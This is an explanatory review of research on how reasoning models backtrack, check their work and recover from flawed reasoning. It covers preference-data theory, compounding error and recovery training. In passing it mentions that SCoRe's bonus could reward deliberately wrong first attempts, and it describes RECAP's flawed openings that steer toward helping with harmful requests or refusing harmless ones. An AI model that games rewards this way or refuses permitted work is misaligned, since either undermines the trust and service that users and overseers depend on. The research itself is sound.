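In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's backtracking on ten questions from the AIME, MATH and LiveBench, which includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Pro found and classified the backtracks, and the researchers spot-checked its work. The vast majority of the backtracks served no purpose. R1 tried to fix correct steps, expressed doubt about them without identifying an error, or abandoned a sound approach. In one response, it calculated a triangle's area from two sides and the angle between them,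 then got the same result with Heron's formula.

Ten questions is a very small sample. The prompt may also have biased Gemini's count, because its stated aim was to "count how often my model (who is still rather dumb) backtracks unnecessarily".

Larger studies of other models have found much the same. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using 3,427 responses to math problems from each model. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify each recheck of an intermediate result by four models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. About 85–95% of the rechecks found no error. Both studies found more reflection on the easier MATH-500 problems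 than on the AIME. All the models they tested came out in 2025.

But checking can be worthwhile even if most checks find nothing. In the 50-step example with a 2% error rate, 98.4% of the checks repair nothing, yet accuracy more than doubles. A better test is to remove the checks and measure how much accuracy falls.

By that test, checking after the model has an answer helps little. Kang and colleagues found that everything after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy, though their measure leaves out any repairs made before the first answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "however" less probable, and accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed at any level of difficulty. However, reasoning models already solve nearly all of MATH-500. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that before the answer becomes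 probable, "wait" tends to open a new line of thought or reconsider the current one, and afterward it mostly introduces a double-check.

On hard problems, most successful traces include some backtracking. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt 60 AIME problems 100 times each and scored every line of its traces for how strongly it reversed earlier work. On the 2024 problems, 93–96% of correct traces contained at least one backtrack of modest severity. The first such backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, backtracks made up 4–5% of lines when the answer was right and 21–25% when it was wrong. The comparison mixes problems of different difficulty, so late backtracking may just be a sign that the model can't solve the problem.

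Training on traces with a lot of checking may also help mainly by making a model's first answer more accurate. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct traces that they cut off at either the first answer or the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models scored about 4 points higher on average when trained on the longer traces. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 came from later corrections. The researchers suggest that longer traces expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

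### Resistance to corrupted traces

Zhao and colleagues regard backtracking as part of a broader robustness that models acquire when they learn to reason. To test this, they compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on traces from R1. They gave both models 25 questions of the same kinds as before and damaged each model's output every 100 tokens as it wrote.

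| Damage every 100 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 56% |
| Insert "not" | 28% | 56% |
| Insert "\*MEOW\*" | 28% | 44% |
| Delete five characters | 24% | 48% |

On average, the damage reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by a third and the reasoning model's by an eighth. The models did not always differ this much. Inserting "\*MEOW\*" lowered the accuracy of both by 12 points. Each score also has a standard error of about 4 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because there were so few questions.

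The experiment doesn't show that backtracking made the difference, either. Zhao and colleagues describe the reasoning model as a distilled version of the ordinary one, but DeepSeek-AI built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialized in math, rather than from the ordinary model. Random words are also easier to spot than a plausible but wrong step.

### Which answer a rater prefers

Much of the training that makes models helpful relies on preference data, in which raters compare two responses to the same request. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Zhao and colleagues suspected that raters would penalize backtracking, and they used a language model to simulate a rater.

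They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not trained as a reasoning model, answer 50 MATH and 50 LiveBench questions ten times each. Where they could, they picked two correct answers to the same question, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then chose the better one, following either standard rating instructions or a short prompt asking which was better. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Pro preferred the answer without backtracking and, in brackets, how often it preferred the one with backtracking.

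| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest without backtracking, longest with | Standard | 52% (41%) | 78% (22%) |
| Shortest without backtracking, longest with | Short | 70% (30%) | 94% (6%) |
| Shortest without backtracking, shortest with | Standard | 56% (44%) | 72% (28%) |
| Shortest without backtracking, shortest with | Short | 70% (30%) | 78% (22%) |

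The simulated rater preferred the direct answer in every condition, even when the researchers limited the difference in length. A second rater, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, preferred it 72–78% of the time. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 27 LiveBench pairs and 18 MATH pairs, so a 56% to 44% split would be 15 choices to 12. The researchers didn't test human raters, and they generated the answers at a temperature of 1.9, which may have made the backtracking unusually rambling.

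More importantly, both answers in every pair were correct, so the comparison reflects the drawbacks of backtracking but not its main benefit, which is being right more often. This represents easy problems fairly, since both answers usually are right. On hard problems, many real pairs would contain a correct answer with backtracking and a wrong one without it, and a rater who can tell which is correct should prefer the one with backtracking.

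### Why winning more comparisons can mean a lower score

Even if raters make no mistakes, training on their comparisons can favor the worse strategy, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much. Suppose a model faces ten problems and can answer directly or reason carefully. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect correctness and brevity.

| | Each of nine easy problems | The hard problem | Total | Comparisons won |
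|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Careful reasoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 1 |

Direct answering wins nine of the ten comparisons but has a lower total score than careful reasoning, because it leads by only 0.05 in each win and trails by 0.95 in its one loss. If careful reasoning scored 0.85 on every problem instead, it would still win one comparison and lose nine, but its total would be 8.5, and direct answering would have the higher total. The wins and losses are the same in both cases, so a training method that uses only this information can't choose the better approach in both.

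In the toy model, an outcome reward preserves reasoning until about 90% of the problems are easy. A simple count of comparisons ignores the size of each gain or loss, so it would favor skipping reasoning once more than half of the problems are easy.

### The theorem on preference data

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of m strategies, such as answering directly or backtracking often. Training changes only which strategy the model uses for which question. The model sorts questions into a limited number of internal categories. There are far more possible questions than strategies or categories, so the model can't learn the best strategy for each question separately. They assume that raters compare every pair of strategies on every question and never make a mistake.

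The theorem says that for any such model, and any training method that uses only these comparisons, there is some way of scoring the responses for which

(best average score the model could have reached) / (average score it reaches) ≥ C · √m

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. If a model has 100 times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst-case loss is ten times as large.

Like the ten-problem example, the proof divides the questions into groups, each with a different best strategy, so that every internal category contains a fairly even mix of groups. After training, each category has some strategy that the model rarely uses. The proof then sets the scores so that this strategy does far better than the others on the questions where it is best, while all strategies score nearly the same on the category's other questions. These scores don't change the ranking of strategies on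 any question, so the training method could not detect them.

This worst case doesn't show how much developers lose in practice. In the ten-problem example, choosing the wrong strategy gives a total only 5% below the best. The proof also doesn't cover backtracking. Zhao and colleagues make that link by arguing that a cautious strategy does fairly well everywhere but is rarely the best on any one question, and that comparisons undervalue such strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) separately proves that no method using only comparisons can always select the best available model, for the similar reason that comparisons don't show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

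Noisy raters can help. Suppose a response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in score. Direct answers then win 51% of the time on the easy problems, while careful reasoning wins 72% of the time on the hard one. Overall, careful reasoning wins 51% of comparisons. But this works only if raters' inconsistency depends in a known way on the difference in scores. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chance of winning depends instead on the ratio of the scores, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to m.

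The most promising remedy is to collect some numerical scores as well. Zhao and colleagues, citing an earlier result from voting theory, state that a number of scores proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss below a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The scores could measure how strong a preference is or flag especially bad responses. In the ten-problem example, scoring both strategies on the hard problem would show that the choice between them matters far more there.

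Developers could also tell raters to declare a tie unless one response is clearly better, which would leave careful reasoning with one win and nine ties. Telling raters to reward backtracking would work too, but only if developers already know that it helps. Where software can check the answers, an outcome reward avoids the problem because it averages actual success rates. The theorem matters most for tasks that need human judgment, such as research reports and trip planning.

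### Could a model backtrack only when it needs to?

The best policy in the ten-problem example is to answer directly on the nine easy problems and reason carefully on the hard one, which scores 9.95 in total. A model that could do this would also win or tie every comparison, so preference training would no longer work against it.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that models can be this selective, because a model has to verify its own work to know when to backtrack, and verification is hard. They take R1's many unnecessary backtracks as a sign that it learned to be cautious in general. But training may have done little to discourage useless checks, since R1's outcome reward did not penalize length.

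Some reasoning models choose badly when to backtrack. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that the first word of the trace largely determines whether models distilled from R1 backtrack. "Okay" leads to long traces with a lot of checking, and "To" leads to short, direct ones. Left to choose, the models mostly backtracked on questions about capital cities, which lowered their accuracy. They mostly didn't backtrack on sums in base 7, where making them do so improved accuracy by up to 60%.

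Nguyen and colleagues blame the training examples. These models learned from a mixture of direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking solutions by R1, and the examples didn't include the reason a problem got one kind or the other. In a separate task, where a model had to choose between branches of a graph, training on one correct path per problem made the model confident in wrong choices as well as right ones, and its solutions became less varied. Adding a short reason for each choice prevented this loss of variety. The poor choices may therefore come from what the examples leave out rather than from a limit on what a model can learn.

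Good evidence also suggests that models have some of the information they would need. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict from a model's internal activity whether its latest answer was correct. They then used the probe to stop an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 on MATH problems once an answer looked likely enough to be right. This cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A stricter threshold cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. But the signal doesn't carry over well to other kinds of problem. A probe trained on grade-school math did little better than chance on logic puzzles.

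Training can teach a model to stop sooner on its own. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) generated several continuations at each step and kept the ones the model gave the highest average probability. The resulting traces tended to be shorter and more accurate. They then trained with GRPO, using this search for two of the eight responses in each group and sampling the other six as usual.

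| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| GRPO with the search | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |

The model used just over half as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy, which means that much of its original output was unnecessary, even on hard problems. But this experiment and the probe mainly concern when to stop. Deciding which intermediate step to recheck is harder, because the model may not yet have an answer to judge.

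Long and colleagues recorded which of a model's past rechecks had found an error. When the model began a new recheck, their program looked up similar cases and instructed it to move on if those had rarely found an error. This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens at about the same accuracy, so the usefulness of a recheck is at least partly predictable. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge their own solutions. The models became better at finding and correcting errors while reasoning, and needed fewer tokens to solve a problem.

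*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) comes closest to showing a model that checks only when it needs to. In one case, a model answered from stored notes and could consult an archive. When the notes were corrupted, the untrained model copied the error, while the trained model consulted the archive and corrected it. The trained model also answered correctly from reliable notes without extra checking. Having an archive made errors easier to check than in a math solution, where a model often has only its own reasoning to compare a step against.

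## How models learn to recover from flawed reasoning

Backtracking is useful only if a model can continue sensibly after a mistake. Solutions without errors contain no examples of this, and a model that trains on easy problems makes few mistakes to practice recovering from. Some developers therefore add flawed reasoning to training.

### Where the flawed reasoning comes from

A model can encounter flawed reasoning in its own samples during reinforcement learning, in the example traces used for fine-tuning, or in an opening that developers write into its trace. In the last case, the model continues from the opening and is trained only on the text it adds.

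| Source | What it can teach | What it can't teach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | To avoid its usual mistakes and repeat corrections that worked | Corrections that it never samples |
| Example traces with errors | The layout of a trace and, if the examples include corrections, the habit of making them | How to handle mistakes unlike those in the examples |
| Flawed openings | To reach a right answer from a bad start | To make a good start |

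The model's own samples contain the most relevant mistakes, but reinforcement learning can reinforce a recovery only after the model has produced one. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took traces in which Qwen3-4B had failed on problems from the 2026 AIME, cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the traces it shows, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later cut and stayed low after that. A group of samples may therefore contain no recovery to reinforce.

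### Compounding error

Robotics researchers encountered this problem, which they call compounding error, long before language model researchers did. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who stays near the middle of the road. If the program makes a small error and drifts toward the edge, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to make another error.

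Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and an imitator that never recovers gets that step and every later one wrong, for a total of T − t + 1 mistakes. The table applies this to an error rate of 0.1%.

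| Steps | Mistakes if the imitator recovers at once | Mistakes if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the mistakes of an imitator that recovers and nearly quadruples those of one that doesn't.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger:

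1. Train the imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost over T steps is then roughly uTε, where ε is how often the imitator errs in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If u is 3, an imitator with a 0.1% error rate makes about 0.3 extra mistakes in 100 steps, compared with a limit of 10 without DAgger. But DAgger helps only if the expert can recover. If one wrong action ruins everything that follows, u is as large as T and the limit is again quadratic in T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without extra assumptions of this kind, no algorithm can avoid quadratic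 growth.

### How far the result applies to text

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation learning in which the situation at each step is the text so far, so a model fine-tuned only on clean traces faces the same risk, though its errors don't necessarily grow with the square of the trace's length.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes imitators trained to minimize the negative log-probability of an expert's actions, as language models are. The analysis assumes that one network makes the choice at every step, that it can represent the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Under these assumptions, for a given number of demonstrations, the upper bound on how far the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's grows only linearly with the number of steps if every step earns a reward. If the total reward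 has a fixed range, as it does when only the final answer counts, the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. In small text-generation experiments, length mostly made little difference, although the results were less clear than the theory.

Real reasoning traces violate some of these assumptions. People and models vary in how they solve the same problem, and Foster and colleagues show that error can again grow quadratically when the expert's choices vary and every step earns a reward. A small model imitating a much larger one may also be unable to represent the larger model's behavior. So compounding error is a real risk for text, but the quadratic formula describes only the worst case.

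Recovery also works differently in text than in driving. A wrong step stays in the trace, but a model that has learned to recover can write a correction after it, which keeps u small. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains the model on situations the model itself produces, but it relies on a reward for the final answer because it has no expert to supply the right next step.

### Errors followed by corrections

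In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) put corrections into pretraining data. They generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school. The most common mistake in such problems is to start computing a quantity before knowing its inputs. At the start of each solution step, the researchers inserted such a mistake with a fixed probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

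The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. Models trained without inserted mistakes solved about 78% of the longest problems. Inserting mistakes into the training data half the time raised this to about 94%, even though those models saw fewer problems for the same number of training tokens.

Training on solutions with inserted mistakes mostly didn't teach the models to make more mistakes. At a 20% insertion rate, they backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A right step was still more likely than a wrong one at each point, and the models mostly generated likely text. Excluding the wrong steps from the training loss made little difference to accuracy.

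Ye and colleagues also found that detecting a mistake is much easier than correcting it. Using the model's internal activity, a small classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity could be computed yet. When software used this signal to make the model rewrite faulty steps, accuracy on the longest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on corrections also failed to teach a model pretrained on clean solutions to correct its mistakes. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it required at least as much training as pretraining on the corrections would have.

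The experiment used one kind of mistake, and the correction always came immediately. In a real trace, a model may detect an error only after building several more steps on it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) handles this case by training the model to issue an explicit command to backtrack. In its sudoku experiments, software then deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note about what went wrong. Training a model to issue the command doesn't teach it how to continue after the note, so the researchers also trained it on examples of notes followed by valid steps.

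### Correcting a first attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) studies corrections made after a complete answer. The model solves a problem, is told to fix any errors, and answers again without knowing whether its first answer was right. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. SCoRe is the method the paper introduces.

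| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all the problems. Fine-tuning hardly increased the number of fixes. One reason is the mismatch that DAgger addresses. As fine-tuning on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same problem appeared in programming. A model fine-tuned on paired answers repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, nearly as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but its second attempts at its own programs were less accurate than its first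 attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, but the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Kumar and colleagues explain that a correct first answer earns the same reward as a corrected mistake, so the model has no incentive to learn correction. This should be most likely on easy problems, where the model can easily learn to be right the first time.

SCoRe prevents the collapse in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's, mistakes included. In the second, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

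bonus = α · (second reward − first reward)

With α = 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating an answer has no effect. Such a bonus could teach a model to get its first attempt wrong deliberately, but there was no sign of this, as first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Removing the bonus cut the improvement between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.6, and removing the first stage instead cut it to 2.2.

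After SCoRe training, the model's second attempts at math problems were 23 points more accurate than the original model's. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first attempts, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. So on math, the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. It learned more about correcting errors in programming, where its second attempt fixed a wrong first answer on 15.2% of HumanEval problems, compared with 7.9% before training.

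In later reasoning models, most correction happens within a single trace. R1-Zero, released four months after SCoRe, learned to recheck its work without a separate second attempt or a bonus for fixing mistakes. On problems too hard to get right in one pass, a model can't avoid the need for correction just by improving its first answer.

### Example traces with uncorrected errors

The structure of a reasoning trace can be useful for fine-tuning even when its content is wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on long traces that included reflection and backtracking. Using traces with wrong answers, or removing words associated with reasoning, had little effect on the model's performance, but the structure of the traces was critical.

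Mazes allow a stricter test because a program can check every step of a search. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) fine-tuned models on traces from A\*, a standard pathfinding method, written out as sentences for 50,000 mazes. Its baseline was fine-tuning on mazes and solutions without traces. *Position* (2025) argues against treating such text as thinking. Based on experiments with maze traces, it suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the traces rather than from their meaning.

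Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, show how wrong content can harm a model and how later training can undo the harm. They sorted the errors in 601 wrong solutions by OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, into six types, including arithmetic slips, invented numbers and forgotten steps. They then inserted these errors into grade-school math solutions and carried each one through the later steps. They fine-tuned the model on 361 versions of the data, some with only the trace or only the answer corrupted, and then trained each resulting model with GRPO on the original problems. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in two attempts.

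| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight short sums with wrong answers | not given here | 69.3% |

The worst version of the wrong content lowered accuracy by 43.6 points, almost to zero, before reinforcement learning with GRPO, but by only 1.8 points afterward. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model the form of a reasoning trace, and that the model finds reasoning that works during reinforcement learning.

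Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why wrong arithmetic should teach more than correct arithmetic, so much of the gap between the eight wrong sums and the eight correct ones is probably chance. Still, nearly all the other sets of short sums also did better than full solutions. The model was small and the problems were short, and reinforcement learning may be less able to repair bad fine-tuning when the model rarely finds a right answer.

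These results show that a model can learn how to lay out its reasoning from flawed examples, and that a reward for right answers can then improve the reasoning itself. They don't show that uncorrected errors teach a model to recover from mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' data, by contrast, every mistake came with an example of how to correct it.

### Starting from a flawed opening

Training a model to continue from flawed openings gives it practice at recovering from bad reasoning without teaching it to write that reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such openings to make models safer, with a method called RECAP. Each opening starts the model's reasoning toward either helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, and the model earns a high reward only if it departs from that reasoning. The other training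 prompts have no opening.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 math problems. They took the openings from a different model and never used them for math. The table compares RECAP with plain DAPO, the method it builds on. The first three rows show the share of safe responses, and the fourth shows a helpfulness score.

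| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a flawed opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| The same requests with no opening | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The improvement on disguised requests matters most because that test had no flawed openings, so the model had learned something more general than how to reject a particular kind of text in its trace. It also wrote about as much as the model trained with DAPO.

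In further tests, safe openings on harmful requests made the model less safe than training with no openings, probably because it could earn the reward by following them. Flawed openings worked best when half of the harmful requests had them. When every harmful request had one, the model got no practice at starting well, and its safety scores fell. Openings of up to 500 words generally helped, but 700-word openings were too long.

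### Getting a signal from easy problems

Flawed openings can also make easy problems useful for training again. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 attempt each of 7,500 MATH problems 128 times. They kept the 2,147 problems it got right 121 to 127 times and took one wrong response to each. They cut that response at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and chose the opening from which the model recovered closest to half the time.

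With such an opening, almost every group of responses includes both right and wrong ones, so training has a signal again. Training on the chosen problems without openings raised average accuracy on five math tests from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training with the openings raised it to 44.5%, while training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems reached 44.0%.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, instead used the wrong solutions of a weaker model and adjusted the length of each opening during training:

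new share = old share + 0.2 × (recovery rate − 0.75)

The share is the fraction of the wrong solution that the model sees, up to one half. It grows by 0.05 if all 16 responses recover and shrinks by 0.05 if half of them do. The table gives average accuracy on five tests for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Openings during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.6% |
| Correct ones from the weaker model | 36.6% |
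| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| Wrong ones from the model itself before training | 40.7% |
| Wrong ones from the weaker model | 42.2% |

The random tokens did nearly as well as the model's own mistakes, so small differences here are weak evidence about which errors are best for training. But Xu and colleagues found that the model's own old mistakes were the hardest to recover from at first and soon became easy. Kim and colleagues saw progress stall, possibly for the same reason. Collecting new mistakes from the improved model raised its average accuracy by another half a point. *Self-ReSET* (2026) keeps its openings current by storing unsafe reasoning that the model produces during training and restarting from there.

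Recovery training in DenoiseRL made the model's responses longer. They averaged 1,843 tokens during training, compared with 974 under ordinary GRPO. RECAP did not lengthen responses.

Correct openings can help on hard problems. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to finish successful solutions to hard problems that they rarely solved from the beginning. This reached the same training reward twice as fast as the best alternative and tripled the final reward. Pass rates can explain when each kind of opening is useful. A correct opening lets the model sometimes solve a problem it would otherwise almost always fail, but it makes an easy problem even easier. A wrong opening makes problems harder, so it is most useful where the model usually succeeds.

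### Should a model follow its trace?

Recovery training teaches a model to give the right answer after bad reasoning. Other researchers have trained models to do the opposite, so that the reasoning matters. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used one small model to write the reasoning and another to answer from it. They trained the second model on correct reasoning with the right answer and on altered reasoning with the wrong answer to which it led. The part of the loss for altered reasoning is

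−log π(wrong answer | question, altered reasoning)

The method makes it harder for the model to go straight from the question to a memorized answer. Dependence on the reasoning is measured as accuracy after correct reasoning minus accuracy after altered reasoning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the method raised this difference from 32.2 to 39.9 points on one set of questions and from 29.2 to 31.2 on another. Some of the increase could come from better answers after correct reasoning, which would also widen the difference.

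The two aims conflict directly if the model has to answer as soon as the flawed reasoning ends, because recovery training rewards the right answer and the other kind of training rewards the wrong one. The log-probability objective has the same effect as recovery training here, since it makes the right answer more probable even after flawed reasoning.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the conflict also arises in practice. The researchers gave each model the first 30% of one of its own responses, either wrong or right, and let it continue. The table shows accuracy on 131 MATH problems.

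| Training | No opening | Wrong opening | Right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Flawed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The model trained on flawed openings did 8.6 points better than the original after a wrong opening but 4.8 points worse after a right one. If it had learned only to recognize errors, it would have improved after wrong openings without getting worse after right ones. It seems instead to have learned to rely somewhat less on any opening. Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild, and the model still did better overall. Relying too little on earlier reasoning can be harmful, though. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* that reasoning models sometimes disregarded correct solutions they had been given and then reached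 wrong ones.

### Visible correction and silent departure

A model can recover from a flawed step and keep its answer dependent on its reasoning if it has room to write more before it answers. It can write a correction after the flawed step, then base its answer on the whole trace, including the correction. If the model instead gives the right answer without correcting the error in writing, the trace no longer explains the answer.

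Accuracy alone can't distinguish correcting a flawed opening from ignoring it. Suppose one model corrects the opening 80% of the time. It answers correctly in 90% of those cases and 5% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 73%. Another model ignores the opening and also gets 73% right, so an outcome reward gives both the same average reward. If both had to answer immediately after the opening, the first model's accuracy would fall to about 5%, while the second's would stay at 73%.

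Causal importance, a measure that Yu and colleagues added to the reward in their experiments, also distinguishes correcting a flaw from ignoring it. If the first half of a trace is flawed, and the probability of the eventual right answer is 5% there and 95% after a correction, causal importance is about 0.25. If the model ignores the flaw and the probability is 95% throughout, causal importance is zero. Rewarding causal importance would therefore be compatible with visible correction, whereas Paul and colleagues' loss for altered reasoning trains the model to accept the error.

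Some measures of how much a model depends on its reasoning don't distinguish between ignoring flawed steps and correcting them. Paul and colleagues found that altering the reasoning lowered accuracy on grade-school math by 21 points for GPT-4 and 56 points for ChatGPT. The smaller drop makes GPT-4 appear to depend less on its reasoning, but it often flagged the altered steps as wrong and wrote correct ones before answering.

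DenoiseRL's examples also show the trained model correcting errors in its written reasoning. In one problem, a school's students divide into six equal groups when one is absent, and the task is to add up all possible enrollments between 150 and 200. The flawed opening finds only 193 and 199 and gives their sum, 392. The trained model writes that it will re-evaluate the problem, keeps the correct formula n = 6k + 1, finds all nine possible values and reaches 1,575. The researchers chose this example to illustrate recovery, so it doesn't show how often the model corrects itself this way.

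In RECAP's strictest test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, so the model could write only its final response. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with RECAP still responded safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after training with DAPO. When it responded safely, it either corrected the unsafe reasoning in the response or departed from it without comment. Departing from the trace is the desired result for a harmful request, because the request alone usually contains enough information to refuse it. On a long math problem, however, a model that ignores its trace also loses the intermediate results it needs.

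The problems used for recovery training may therefore determine which behavior a model learns. When the model can solve a problem without written steps, the easiest way to earn the reward is to ignore a flawed opening. Otherwise, it has to correct the flawed reasoning or start over.

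## How well models recover when flawed reasoning is placed in their trace

Researchers can test recovery by putting a flaw into a model's trace and letting the model continue. In one large study, most models still reached the right answer nearly every time, but in another, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The outcome depends on what the researchers insert and where, and on whether the model needs its trace to solve the problem.

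### The intervention test

The usual test has four steps:

1. The model solves a problem, preferably one it reliably gets right, so that the problem's difficulty can't explain a later failure.
2. The researchers cut the trace partway through and add, replace or rewrite some text.
3. The model continues from the altered trace, usually several times, until it gives an answer.
4. The researchers compare its accuracy and trace length with those of an untouched run.

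Different flaws test different abilities.

| Flaw | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 6 × 7 = 48 | Whether the model checks a result before using it |
| False fact | "Every odd number is prime" | Whether the model compares a claim with what it knows |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph of history in an algebra problem | Whether the model returns to the question |
| Missing step | A jump from the first step to "the answer is" | Whether the model can fill the gap |
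| Paraphrase | The same steps in more formal wording | Whether the model depends on the style of its trace |

Ideally, the untouched run also restarts from the cut, with the original text in place. Otherwise, the restart rather than the flaw could cause a change in accuracy or length.

### A flawed step in the model's own trace

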